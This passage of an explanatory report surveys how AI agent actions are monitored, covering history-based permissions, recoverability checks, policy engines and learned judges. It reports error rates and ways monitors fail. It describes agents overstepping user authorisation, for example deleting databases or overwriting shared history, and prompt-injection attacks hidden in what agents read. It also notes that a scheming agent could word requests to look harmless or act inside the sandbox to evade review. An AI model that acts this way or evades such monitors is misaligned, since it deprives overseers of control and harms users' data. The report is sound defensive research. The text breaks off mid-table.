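Basin and colleagues also note that most monitors can only observe changes made by administrators. If an administrator shortens the retention period on the vendor's website, a monitor that is notified of the change can refuse later column drops. If the agent has already dropped the column, the monitor can only raise an alarm. A monitor that reads only the agent's trace would miss the change in both cases.

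### Whose history counts

Permissions that depend on history are much older than AI agents. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash formalised a rule for financial analysts, who may not advise a company if they have inside information about its competitor. Suppose a firm has files on two oil companies and a bank. A new analyst may open any of them. After opening one oil company's file, the analyst may still open the bank's file but not the other oil company's.

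A fixed list of who may open which file can't express this rule, because it would either take away the analyst's free choice or permit both oil files. The computer has to store who has accessed what. In Brewer and Nash's example, an analyst falls sick and a colleague has to take over the work. Whether the colleague may do so depends on which files they have already opened, and fixed permissions don't record that.

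Brewer and Nash insisted on keeping one history for each person across all programs, because otherwise an analyst could read both oil files by opening them in different programs. An agent's monitor has the same weakness if its record restarts every session. The monitor also has to keep the history of the database, not just of each agent, because if one agent shortens the retention period and another drops the column, the danger won't be visible in either agent's history.

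They also considered information passing between people. One analyst could copy facts about oil company A into the bank's file, where a colleague who works on oil company B would read them. To prevent this, they added a rule that nobody may write to one company's file while able to read undisguised information about another. The rule is strict, and history-based rules in general can obstruct legitimate work. For example, if every analyst opens oil company A's file first, nobody may work on B.

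### Recoverability is about possible futures

"The data stays recoverable" is a harder rule to monitor than "no drop while retention is short". It means that at every moment of the run, some sequence of further steps would bring the data back. In *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport (1998) studies claims of this form, "always possibly P". He notes that the standard logic for describing single runs has no formula for them, but that one can state and prove such a claim for a particular system, given a mathematical model of it.

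Suppose agents at two companies each shorten the retention period and drop a column, leaving identical logs. One company also copies its database to another provider every night and keeps each copy for two months. That company can restore the column on day 3, and the other can't. A monitor with only the logs would have to treat the two runs alike, so monitors also need a model of the environment that includes where the copies are, when they expire and who can restore them.

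With such a model, a monitor can check recoverability. Let Rec(s) be true if the data is recoverable in state s. Rec(s) depends only on the modelled state, so "Rec is true in every state" is a safety property of the sequence of states. But the monitor also has to look ahead, because Rec can become false just because time passes.

A practical version would calculate when the last usable copy of a dropped column will expire if nobody intervenes. The monitor would refuse any call that brings this date to less than, say, 14 days after the drop. It would give these answers:

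| Situation | Last copy expires | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Retention is 30 days, agent asks to drop the column | Day 30 after the drop | Allow |
| Retention is 1 day, agent asks to drop the column | Day 1 | Refuse |
| Agent dropped the column an hour ago, asks to cut retention to 1 day | Day 1 | Refuse |
| Agent dropped the column 20 days ago, asks to cut retention to 1 day | Day 20 | Allow |
| Retention is 1 day, another provider keeps a copy for 60 days, agent asks to drop the column | About day 60 | Allow |

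The three-state machine would have refused the last two requests, so the model makes the monitor more permissive as well as safer. The model also covers hazards that the machine's author didn't think of. If someone switches off the snapshots, the machine stays in "normal" and allows the drop, but a monitor with an up-to-date inventory finds no copy and refuses the drop.

The protection depends on the model's accuracy. Lamport stresses that proofs of this kind concern a mathematical model and may not establish anything about the system itself. The model's inventory must not count backups as separate copies if they are stored inside the volume they protect, as PocketOS's were. Omitting a real copy does less damage, since it only leads to unnecessary refusals. An operator should therefore count a copy only after someone has restored data from it successfully, though few companies are likely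 to test every copy regularly.

### What agent logs leave out

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) sort rules by what a monitor needs to apply them. Some rules require only the current call. Others depend on data from earlier in the run or on how much time has passed. Rules that depend on the meaning of a text are beyond the kind of monitor they studied.

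Two recorded runs of a banking agent show the value of earlier data. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. One payment goes to a supplier whose account number appears among the past transactions, and the other goes to an attacker whose number appears only in an email. A rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of successful attacks in the banking tasks but also fired in 11 of 25 harmless runs. A rule that flagged only transfers to accounts absent from earlier account data caught 70.0% and fired in 6 of the 25. Remembering the account data therefore removed nearly half of the false alarms but missed some attacks that the first rule had caught. The runs came from GPT-4o, an old model, and all the harmful ones involved an attacker.

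For a case like the storage example, the monitor would also need times and system states. Kekatos and colleagues checked three collections of recorded agent runs and found that none contained real timestamps, structured records of the system's state, or labels for whether an action was reversible, so they had to write their own logs to test rules about time. In one test, where consent lasted 24 hours, their monitor permitted an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. These tests confirm that a monitor can apply such rules, but they don't show that the rules work well on real agents.

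Kekatos and colleagues propose logging twelve fields for every event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, data source, approval, session, state before, state after, and trust domain, which indicates how far to trust the information. They argue that the software around an agent could record these with little overhead. But no field is reserved for when a backup expires or who can restore it, so an operator worried about irreversible loss would have to include those facts in the two state fields.

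### Rules that need two runs

A monitor with a complete log and a perfect model of the environment would still miss some harm. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) study rules about a system's whole set of runs. One example is a limit on the average response time over all runs, where whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. They call a rule k-safety if k finite traces are always enough to prove a violation. An ordinary safety property needs only one trace, so it is 1-safety.

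Pandey and colleagues apply this theory to agents. The failure they define, in which permitted actions together break a global policy, can involve one run or a group of runs. The policy has five parts:

- The agent stays within the user's task.
- Its disclosures depend only on information that the declared purpose lets it use.
- Its outputs don't draw on forbidden sources.
- Its disclosures stay within the user's consent, both one by one and in total.
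- It uses delegated authority only after someone has confirmed that the authority still holds.

They then arrange monitors on a ladder, where each level can observe everything the previous one could and something more.

| What the monitor can also observe | Failure it can now detect |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a black-box view | None |
| An estimate of the user's intent | An action outside the task |
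| Labels for data and purpose | Use of labelled data for the wrong purpose |
| Where data came from | Output from a forbidden source |
| What the user consented to | A single disclosure beyond consent |
| Delegated authority and its renewal | Use of authority that nobody has reconfirmed |
| Running totals | Disclosures that exceed consent only in total |
| Transfers between domains | Labelled data flowing to the wrong place, with some false alarms |
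| Two runs side by side | Disclosure that depends on facts outside the purpose |

The order of the middle levels reflects how Pandey and colleagues chose to divide the failures. None of the levels covers backups or deleted data, so an operator worried about the storage example would have to add an inventory of copies. Unlike the other rows, the last one requires a second run, which no additional information about a single run can replace.

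Their example is the scheduling assistant that is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. It offers slot 10 when the user has an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when the meeting is a confidential interview. Both slots are free in both runs, so the choice of slot can reveal why the user is busy.

The rule against this says that, for any two runs t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

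In this rule, low(t) is the task and other non-sensitive input, and hi(t) is the sensitive context, here the full calendar. D picks out the part of that context the agent may use for its purpose, which is whether each slot is free. obs(t) is what the agent discloses, and α keeps the features of the disclosure that matter to the policy, such as which slots it offers and to whom. The two runs above agree on everything the assistant may use but differ in what it offers, so together they break the rule.

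A single run can never break the rule, because any run compared with itself gives the same disclosure. A monitor that flags a single run has therefore raised a false alarm, so a monitor that never raises false alarms must accept every run and detects no violations. This impossibility proof holds however capable the monitor is, because it doesn't depend on how the monitor reaches its decisions.

The theorem applies only to monitors that never raise a false alarm. A monitor could catch these leaks by blocking every offer once the assistant has read the reasons, but it would also block many harmless offers. The theorem also doesn't cover prevention. Pandey and colleagues point out that the agent could generate its disclosure from the permitted information alone. If the assistant receives a calendar that shows only free and busy slots, its choice can't depend on the reasons. For this example,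 this is much simpler than comparing runs, though an assistant that also has to prepare its user for the interview will need the full calendar for that task.

Comparing runs is also harder when the agent behaves randomly, as language models often do. An assistant that picks between two free slots by tossing a coin will offer different slots in half of all pairs of runs, even if it leaks nothing. The auditor therefore needs many runs to tell whether the reason affects how often the agent offers each slot. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of runs can establish this with certainty for every possible agent.

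### Judges with one run and with two

Pandey and colleagues tested the calendar leak on nine language models acting as judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran ten versions of the scenario three times each. When the judges reviewed one action at a time, eight never blocked anything in the leaking runs. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in 3 of 30 leaking runs, but also in 1 of 30 runs where nothing leaked, so its blocks probably reflected general caution.

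All nine judges blocked an obvious unauthorised forwarding of data in 30 of 30 cases, so they were not simply approving everything. When the same models received both runs together, eight flagged the leak in 30 of 30 cases, but Llama-4-Maverick did so in only 17 of 30, so providing both runs does not guarantee that a judge will detect the leak. Pandey and colleagues don't report how often the models would have flagged two runs that leaked nothing, so the method's false-positive rate is unknown.

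Their audit of a real agent suggests that false positives could be a problem. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 80 scheduling episodes in which only the hidden reason varied, and an initial analysis found a statistically significant leak. When they read the outputs, they saw that the agent had offered identical slots in both conditions and that their software had counted an incidental difference in wording as a leak. After correcting this, they found no leaks, which puts the true rate below 3.7% with 95% confidence. The agent also made no mistakes in ten tests with a planted instruction to forward data and ten with a narrow limit on sharing, but ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

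An auditor can create matched runs like these by changing one hidden fact and running the agent again. A company watching live agents rarely gets such a pair, because each real calendar occurs only once. None of the six guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs this way, though their survey was based on published designs, not tests of the software.

### Most destructive sequences need only one run

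The impossibility result applies to a particular kind of disclosure. Whether the finance department can recover its column depends on what the agents did and which copies exist, not on what an agent would have done if some hidden fact had been different. A monitor can therefore catch this loss from one history, if that history covers everyone who changes the database. The same is true of purchases that exceed a daily limit and of a swapped database name.

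Pandey and colleagues' calendar test with a disclosure limit is closer to these cases. The agent, Qwen3-30B, exceeded the limit in a third of runs even when a guard checked each action's purpose. It never exceeded the limit in 60 runs with a guard that kept a running total and refused any disclosure beyond the limit. That guard blocked nothing in 120 control runs that stayed within the rules. The other model, Gemma-4, stayed within the limit without any guard.

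These tasks were small and synthetic, the researchers had set the limit in advance, and a running total is among the easiest things to store. An operator trying to prevent destructive harm would first have to decide which quantities, copies and dates to track. A company probably already has a rule that limits spending, but it may not have written down how long a dropped column must stay restorable.

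## How well do policy engines catch harmful sequences?

Suppose the company in the storage example decides that a dropped column must stay restorable for at least 14 days. A policy engine can enforce that decision on every agent. *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025) builds its rules from an event that triggers the rule, the conditions to check, and a response, such as asking the user to confirm. A rule of this kind for the storage example could look like this:

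```
When an agent asks to:  drop a column or a table
Check that:             the database keeps its snapshots for at least 14 days
Otherwise:              refuse, and tell the agent to ask the database's owner
```

Before passing on a call to drop a column, the engine looks up the retention period and compares it with 14, then either lets the call through or returns a refusal to the agent. It needs no record of earlier calls to catch an agent that shortens the period and then drops a column, because the shorter period is still visible in the database's settings. To catch the reverse order, it also needs a record of recent drops, either its own or the database's.

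The wording of a rule also determines what happens when a fact is missing. If the lookup fails, the rule above refuses the drop, because the check has not succeeded. A rule that said "refuse if the period is under 14 days" would let the drop through, since nothing shows that the period is short. For this reason, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, prefer the stricter wording for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

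### Gates that check the database first

The simplest engines judge each call by its arguments and the current state of the system. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four such rules, called gates, on the airline part of τ²-bench. In this benchmark, simulated customers ask an agent to book, change and cancel flights under a written policy. The booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. In 78% of a small model's failures, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

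One gate blocks cancellations that the fare rules don't allow, and two others check baggage and passenger numbers. The fourth uses a little history, blocking changes to any record the agent has not read in the current session. With the gates in place, the share of runs GPT-4o-mini completed rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test was not repeated. Both models are now old.

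Nearly all the gain came from the cancellation gate, which fired 161 times and was right every time. Another gate was right only 5% of the times it fired, but an operator who looked only at the overall score would have kept both.

Reddy and colleagues also let a call go ahead if a gate crashes, so that a bug in a gate doesn't block legitimate work. That is reasonable for calls that handle baggage fees, but a poor choice for calls that drop database columns. The gates added little in the retail part of the benchmark, where the tools themselves reject many forbidden requests. Gates probably help most with services like Railway's, which at the time of the PocketOS accident deleted a volume for anyone with a valid token.

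### Rules compiled from a written policy

Yu and colleagues try to automate writing the gates. Their compiler splits a policy document into clauses, and a language model turns each clause into candidate rules, using a fixed list of conditions. The model does this five times, and the compiler keeps the rules that appear in most of the attempts. Ordinary software then checks whether each rule can work with the available tools. Enforcing the rules while the agent runs does not involve a language model.

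The finished gate takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, not from the agent's claims. It also tracks consent, and each "yes" from the customer covers only one attempted change. If a booking fails because of a formatting error, the agent has to ask again before it retries.

Many of the candidate rules were faulty, and the software repaired or rejected 29 of 79 for the airline policy (37%) and 7 of 53 for the retail policy (13%). For example, the retail policy requires the agent to authenticate customers at the start. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so the agent could never have used any tool. After repairs and the removal of duplicates and minority candidates, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate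 test, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

The study then used a separate set of hand-written rules to count how many of the agent's changes to the database violated the policy. The agent was a small open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes made | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that violated the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
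| Runs completed successfully | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

In the airline tasks, the agent made a third as many changes with the gate as without it, because the gate refused 226 attempts. It still completed at least as many tasks. Its chance of completing a task in all three runs rose from 23% to 37%, a statistically significant gain. In the retail tasks, the agent was almost as active with the gate as without it, and the small fall in completed runs could be due to chance.

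The starting rates depend on a strict reading of the policy, under which every change needs its own "yes". If one "yes" can cover a batch of announced changes, the airline rate falls from 36.8% to 2.6% and the retail rate from 13.6% to 5.3%. The improvement is still large, but it mostly concerns one simple sequence, asking before acting. The confirmation rule accounted for 61% of the airline refusals and 84% of the retail ones. These results are good evidence that an engine can enforce a written order of steps, but much weaker evidence about combinations that no written policy mentions, as in the storage example.

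### Legitimate work that the rules refuse

A rule can pass every structural check and still be wrong. The airline policy prohibits modifying basic economy flights but lets customers upgrade the cabin. The compiled rule blocked both. Of the 43 airline refusals that Yu and colleagues reviewed from a replay of successful runs, at least four were wrong for this reason. The hand-written rules they used for judging contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules couldn't have revealed it.

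A worse mistake appeared in a trial with a telecom company's policy, which tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before it sends a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time the agent should send one. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by applying the rule to recordings of an agent running without a gate. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

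The gate's drawbacks were greatest when it had to resist attackers. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in what an agent reads, most of the rules check whether the user named the recipient, file or web page that a tool call would act on.

| Simulated work | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
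| Banking | 46.5%, 0.0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
| Travel booking | 10.0%, 3.6% | 75.0%, 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3%, 0.0% | 87.5%, 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5%, 0.0% | 90.5%, 14.3% |

A banking customer usually names the person to pay or has paid them before. But someone who asks an agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted in Slack doesn't give the article's address, so the agent has to get it from the Slack message. An attacker's link also reaches the agent through something it reads, so the rule treats both links the same way. Yu and colleagues conclude that no tuning of this rule would stop it from blocking legitimate requests like this one. A company would have to accept another source of approved targets, such as its staff directory, but the researchers did not test whether that would allow attacks again.

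Yu and colleagues wrote the AgentDojo policies themselves and designed parts of the compiler with three of these four kinds of work in mind. The zeros may therefore overstate how well the method works. The loss on Slack matters more because it occurred even with policies written for the benchmark.

### Following data from one step to the next

Other engines track where data came from. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent given maintenance instructions to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into an internet domain's public record. Both steps are routine, but the value is the server's credential, so the update discloses it.

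Their gate stores short, scrambled fragments of what the agent reads, along with their source. When a later call would carry content across a protected boundary, the gate checks the call's arguments for those fragments, even if the agent has permission to use the tool. The gate also ties each human approval to the exact arguments the person saw, with an expiry time and a limited number of uses. An approval to pay one supplier doesn't cover another, and an operator can cap the total of a series of payments. A separate ledger detects repeated requests to the same target and prompts for approval again.

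The data check could catch many disclosures that no check of single calls would notice. But the gate denied at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, because ordinary office work is largely copying content from one place to another. Zhang and colleagues also report a case that got past the data check. The 153 attack records they collected mainly describe how such attacks work and don't show how often the gate catches them.

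### When labels spread

Recording a sensitivity label takes fewer resources than storing fragments. Schneider and colleagues propose combining the policies of all the tools an agent will use before the session starts. Each tool's policy states how sensitive its data may be, whether that data may leave the company, in which network zones the tool may run and how long a session may last. The combined policy covers the whole session and uses the highest sensitivity, the strictest rule on data leaving the company, the zones that all the tools share and the shortest time limit. Adding a tool can therefore tighten the rules but never loosen them. If no workable policy remains, the session doesn't start.

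The label can rise during the session but never fall. Once the agent has read confidential data, every later call must meet the rules for confidential data, and the software ends the session if a call would break them.

Schneider and colleagues tried this on 16 policies, which form 120 pairs and 560 sets of three. The default mode, which requires every tool to have clearance for the most sensitive data in the session, blocked 79.2% of the pairs and 95.5% of the sets of three. For example, a planning tool cleared only for internal data could not share a session with a database of confidential records, even if no data left the company. A looser mode drops the clearance requirement but still keeps confidential data away from outward-facing tools. It blocked 42.5% of the pairs and 60.5% of the sets of three.

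These are shares of the possible combinations in a catalogue, not of the tasks people want done, so the share of wanted tasks blocked could be lower in practice. But those blocked could also include the work a company bought the agent to do. The complaints agent from earlier needs both customer records and a channel that outside contractors can see. Either mode would probably stop it from starting, even on a day when it would only have posted opening hours.

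Labels also accumulate over time. If one task in ten involves a confidential file, and tasks are independent, a session has a 65% chance of carrying the label after ten tasks and an 88% chance after twenty. Once the session has the label, the agent can't send anything outside, even messages unrelated to the file. Schneider and colleagues suggest splitting long chains of tools into smaller ones, each with its own combined policy. That would let the agent do much of the useful work that the label blocks, but a file saved in one session would have to keep its label when another session opened it. A milder response to a label, such as the approval request in Waghmare and Sufi's session guard, also helps.

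Sensitivity labels would not catch the harmful sequence in the storage example. The tool that sets the retention period and the tool that drops the column could have the same label and run in the same zone, and neither sends data anywhere.

### What a commercial engine can express

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has sold a policy engine for agents since March 2026. The engine sits in a gateway between the agent and its tools, outside the agent's code, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Security staff can describe a rule in ordinary language, and the product converts it into Cedar, a language for access rules.

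Cedar evaluates one request at a time. In August AWS added Dogwood, which extends Cedar with rules about earlier calls. An example rule in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if somebody approved selling the same number of the same shares within the past hour. Dogwood's rules can also count earlier calls, add up amounts, or require that a condition has held since some event.

For the storage example, an operator could provide a small tool that looks up the retention period and reports whether it is long enough. A rule could then allow a database to be dropped only if the tool had recently returned yes for that database and nobody had changed the period through the gateway since. This rule would cover the original order of events.

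The reverse order is only partly covered, because a rule can look back no further than 24 hours and only within one session. If an agent drops the column on Monday and shortens the period on Wednesday, no rule can take the drop into account. The same is true if two agents take the two steps in separate sessions an hour apart. The software that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier, so it can reset a limit on the number of calls by starting a new session. AWS allows at most 25 history-based policies per engine, each with up to three history conditions. Changing one of these policies ends the open sessions, and their history is lost.

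A small error in a history rule can let a harmful sequence through. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes AWS's example of a $5,000 cap on transfers. If an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment, a rule that adds up completed transfers finds none and allows all three. Changing one word makes the rule add up requested transfers instead, and it then refuses the third.

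Rules that depend on earlier calls also have drawbacks. AWS's software for mathematically analysing Cedar rules doesn't work on them, so AWS made Dogwood a separate language. They can also take longer to evaluate as the record of events grows. And the record has to be trustworthy, which means its timestamps must be reliable and different customers' histories must be kept separate.

### Which facts, and whose foresight?

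An engine's form may matter less than the policy and facts it is given. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) applied one policy in three forms: a logic program, from which a solver derives whether to refuse; ordinary code with hand-written checks and risk scores; and instructions to a language model. Given the same facts about the tools and the task, all three judged all 20 scenarios correctly, including eight that involved several steps.

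Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect scores show only that each version follows the policy. Performance fell substantially when they removed the rules about tool combinations and unexpected effects. Suppose an agent reads customer records from a database and then publishes a report on GitHub. To refuse the second step, any of the three versions needs the information that the database holds sensitive data, that GitHub is outside the company and that the task doesn't include publishing. It also needs a rule that connects these facts.

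More information doesn't always lead to better decisions. In a separate test, Ravindran and Deochake used the three versions to decide which tools to admit from a set of eight harmless ones and a malicious copy of each. All three versions were 88% accurate when given each tool's description, its system calls and its behaviour in a trial run. Adding an analysis of the source code made them reject more harmless tools, because a legitimate administrator's tool has many of the same powers as a malicious one. The hand-written code rejected five of the eight harmless tools.

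Policy engines can miss changes made outside the calls they check. Zhang and colleagues point out that a check on tool calls receives the proposed call, but the programs it starts and the remote services it contacts can have further effects. AWS's engine likewise checks only what passes through its gateway, though AWS has since released a version of Dogwood that runs locally and a sandbox for agents built on it. Rules that look up the current state handle these outside changes better than rules that rely on a history of calls. For example, the 14-day rule reads the current setting, so it still works after an administrator changes the period outside the gateway.

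### The case for fixed rules

Someone who accepts most of these criticisms could still prefer policy engines to a model's judgment, because fixed rules, like denylists, give consistent answers that an agent can't change by arguing. The rules also don't depend on which model the agent uses. When Yu and colleagues reused their ten airline rules with a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, the share of changes that were violations fell from 86.9% to 7.1%. The agent made only 28 changes in 250 runs with the rules, so the 7.1% is a rough estimate.

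Fixed rules are also fast. Yu and colleagues' gate took about three microseconds per decision, so it can check every call in a long run. A model-based check they built for comparison made the airline runs 74% longer, with no significant difference in completed tasks.

Fixed rules are also easy to audit. Yu and colleagues' gate returns the relevant sentence of the policy with each refusal. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed 63 test scenarios from their gate's records, and every reconstruction matched the live version. Consistency also makes mistakes easier to fix. The telecom rule was wrong almost every time it mattered, so a replay exposed the error before anyone used the rule. As a similar precaution, AWS offers a mode that only logs what a new rule would have decided.

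Having a model draft the rules and software check them takes less work than writing the rules by hand. Compiling the airline policy with a leading commercial model cost $1.02, and the free local version did no worse. But the software checks only whether a rule can function, not whether it matches the policy's meaning or whether a rule is missing. Of the 40 violations that got past the retail gate, 21 concerned two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. The compiler also works from the written policy, so a company whose policy never mentions snapshot retention would get no rule to protect the column.

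## How well does learned judgment catch harmful sequences?

If an agent shortens the snapshot retention period and then requests to drop a column, a learned judge that receives both calls could infer that the column will soon be unrecoverable, even without a written rule about snapshots. The agent's own model could infer this before requesting the second call. But nearly all published error rates are for single actions rather than sequences, and most come from the companies that make the judges.

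### What the judges receive

In Claude Code's auto mode, the judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the judge into approving something, and it removes tool results because an attacker's instructions usually arrive that way. As a result, the judge lacks some facts. If the user never named a particular job, for example, the judge can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up.

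Anthropic also tested judges that received different amounts of information. A judge that also received explanations and results did worse on a set of real harmful actions, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read. A judge that received only the tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The judge works in two stages. First, the model quickly decides whether to block the call, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it gets the same input again, reasons step by step, and either confirms the block or clears the call.

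Calls to read-only tools, edits to files inside the project folder, and calls covered by a narrow allow rule never reach the judge. Anthropic exempts the edits because a team can review them through version control. Deny rules and explicit ask rules also apply before the judge reviews a call, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*.

If an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, the judge checks the instruction at the handover. When the second agent finishes, the judge reads the full record of its actions. This is the only check of a finished sequence that Anthropic describes, and it comes after the actions have run. If the judge finds a problem, it can only attach a warning for the first agent.

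Codex's judge, Auto-review, has a narrower job. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it reviews only requests that would otherwise wait for a person's approval, such as a command that needs to leave the sandbox, a blocked network request or an edit outside the permitted folders. It receives more context than Anthropic's judge, including relevant tool results and the agent's visible messages. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. In the storage example, it could in principle look up the retention period.

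Auto-review checks calls to outside tools only if they require approval, which depends partly on the tool's annotations. Waghmare and Sufi's comparison suggests that such annotations aren't always reliable, so calls to a mislabelled database tool might not be reviewed. If another agent had made the earlier retention change in a separate session, neither judge would have that change in its record.

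### How often auto mode is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for auto mode from three sets of tool calls. The first contained 10,000 real calls by its own staff. The second contained 52 real cases of "overeager" behaviour, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had authorised. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
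|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. At these rates, the two stages catch 83 of the harmful actions and block about 4,000 harmless ones, so about one block in 49 stops harm. The first stage alone would catch about 93 harmful actions but block about 85,000 harmless ones. Adding the second stage therefore avoids about 81,000 needless blocks but lets through ten more harmful actions.

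This is a good tradeoff for most work. A needless block usually just makes the agent retry once, but frequent blocks would lead users to turn the judge off. The tradeoff looks worse when one of the ten extra misses could erase a customer database, which is a reason to add fixed rules for a few such actions.

The 17% miss rate is imprecise, since nine misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out losses that nobody connected with the agent, as in the storage example.

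In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but misjudged how far the user's consent went. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the judge applied that approval to the new one. Anthropic had found no change to the judge's instructions that fixed this without drawbacks that outweighed the benefit.

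This weakness matters in the storage example, where the user asked for lower storage costs. Shortening the retention period is a natural way to reduce them, and a judge could easily treat the request as covering the deletion of an unused column too. However, Anthropic instructs its judge to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised, so auto mode might block the column drop simply because the user never asked for it, without connecting it to the retention period. If the user had asked the agent to remove unused columns, the judge would not have that reason to block the drop and would need to detect the danger of combining it with the shorter retention period.

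### People as the baseline

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the judge replaces. Anthropic called the judge a clear improvement over running agents with no checks, but arguably worse than carefully reviewing every action. In August, Anthropic published evidence that few people review actions that carefully.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

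Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that auto mode let through. Using both would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

The testers had less reason to be careful than someone working on their own company's database. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study, who were asked to review requests, refused a much larger share of the unsafe ones, although those were harder to recognise. The 13.6% figure is a fair baseline for people who click through prompts while doing something else. Most users probably do this, since they approve 97% of prompts. The figure is too low for a person who stops to examine one important change, and Anthropic still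 recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June that its safety software had flagged. A model graded each one for how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

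Anthropic has since begun giving the judge the project's current Git status before a Git command that could discard unsaved work, such as a hard reset. It also gives the judge information about whether an upload's destination is public or private. It mentions no similar lookup for database backups or retention periods.

These additions came partly from a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into real records of programming work. After Anthropic changed the judge, Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had received and on others that it had not. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

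The same announcement reports a test in which the testing company Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with no judge, so most of the difference must come from the agents' own models rather than the judges.

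Auto mode now affects far more users than it did in March. According to Anthropic, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode by default and no longer restrict it to certain plans.

### OpenAI's figures

Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, including irreversible operations, unintended data transfers and weakened security settings. It refused 90.3% of them. Anthropic reported 83% for its own product in March, but the figures can't be used to rank the two products, because Anthropic used real cases and the companies may have defined harm differently.

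Auto-review approved 99.1% of the real requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. If the staff were always right, its false-positive rate would be 0.9%. But users approve nearly everything, so high agreement is easy to reach and doesn't show that the approved actions were safe. Some of Auto-review's refusals may also have been correct.

At the time, Auto-review used GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models were better at recognising risk and working out what the user wanted, so newer versions may well do better. They also caution that testers misled the judge into approving some commands. An agent hiding its intentions could write a request that looked harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review never checks.

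The last limitation also applies to honest mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a week's work inside the project folder. The 90.3% describes how well the judge handles the requests it receives and excludes harm from actions that never reach it.

### The test on 128 ambiguous requests

An independent test in April 2026 produced much worse figures for auto mode. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The user's aim was always clear, but the requests differed in how precisely they named the target, how many items they might cover and how risky the setting was. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The agent may cancel only that user's job for that ticket, not others with similar names.

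The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. A model labeled each action by comparing it with a fixed list of permitted targets. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44.

| Actions | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
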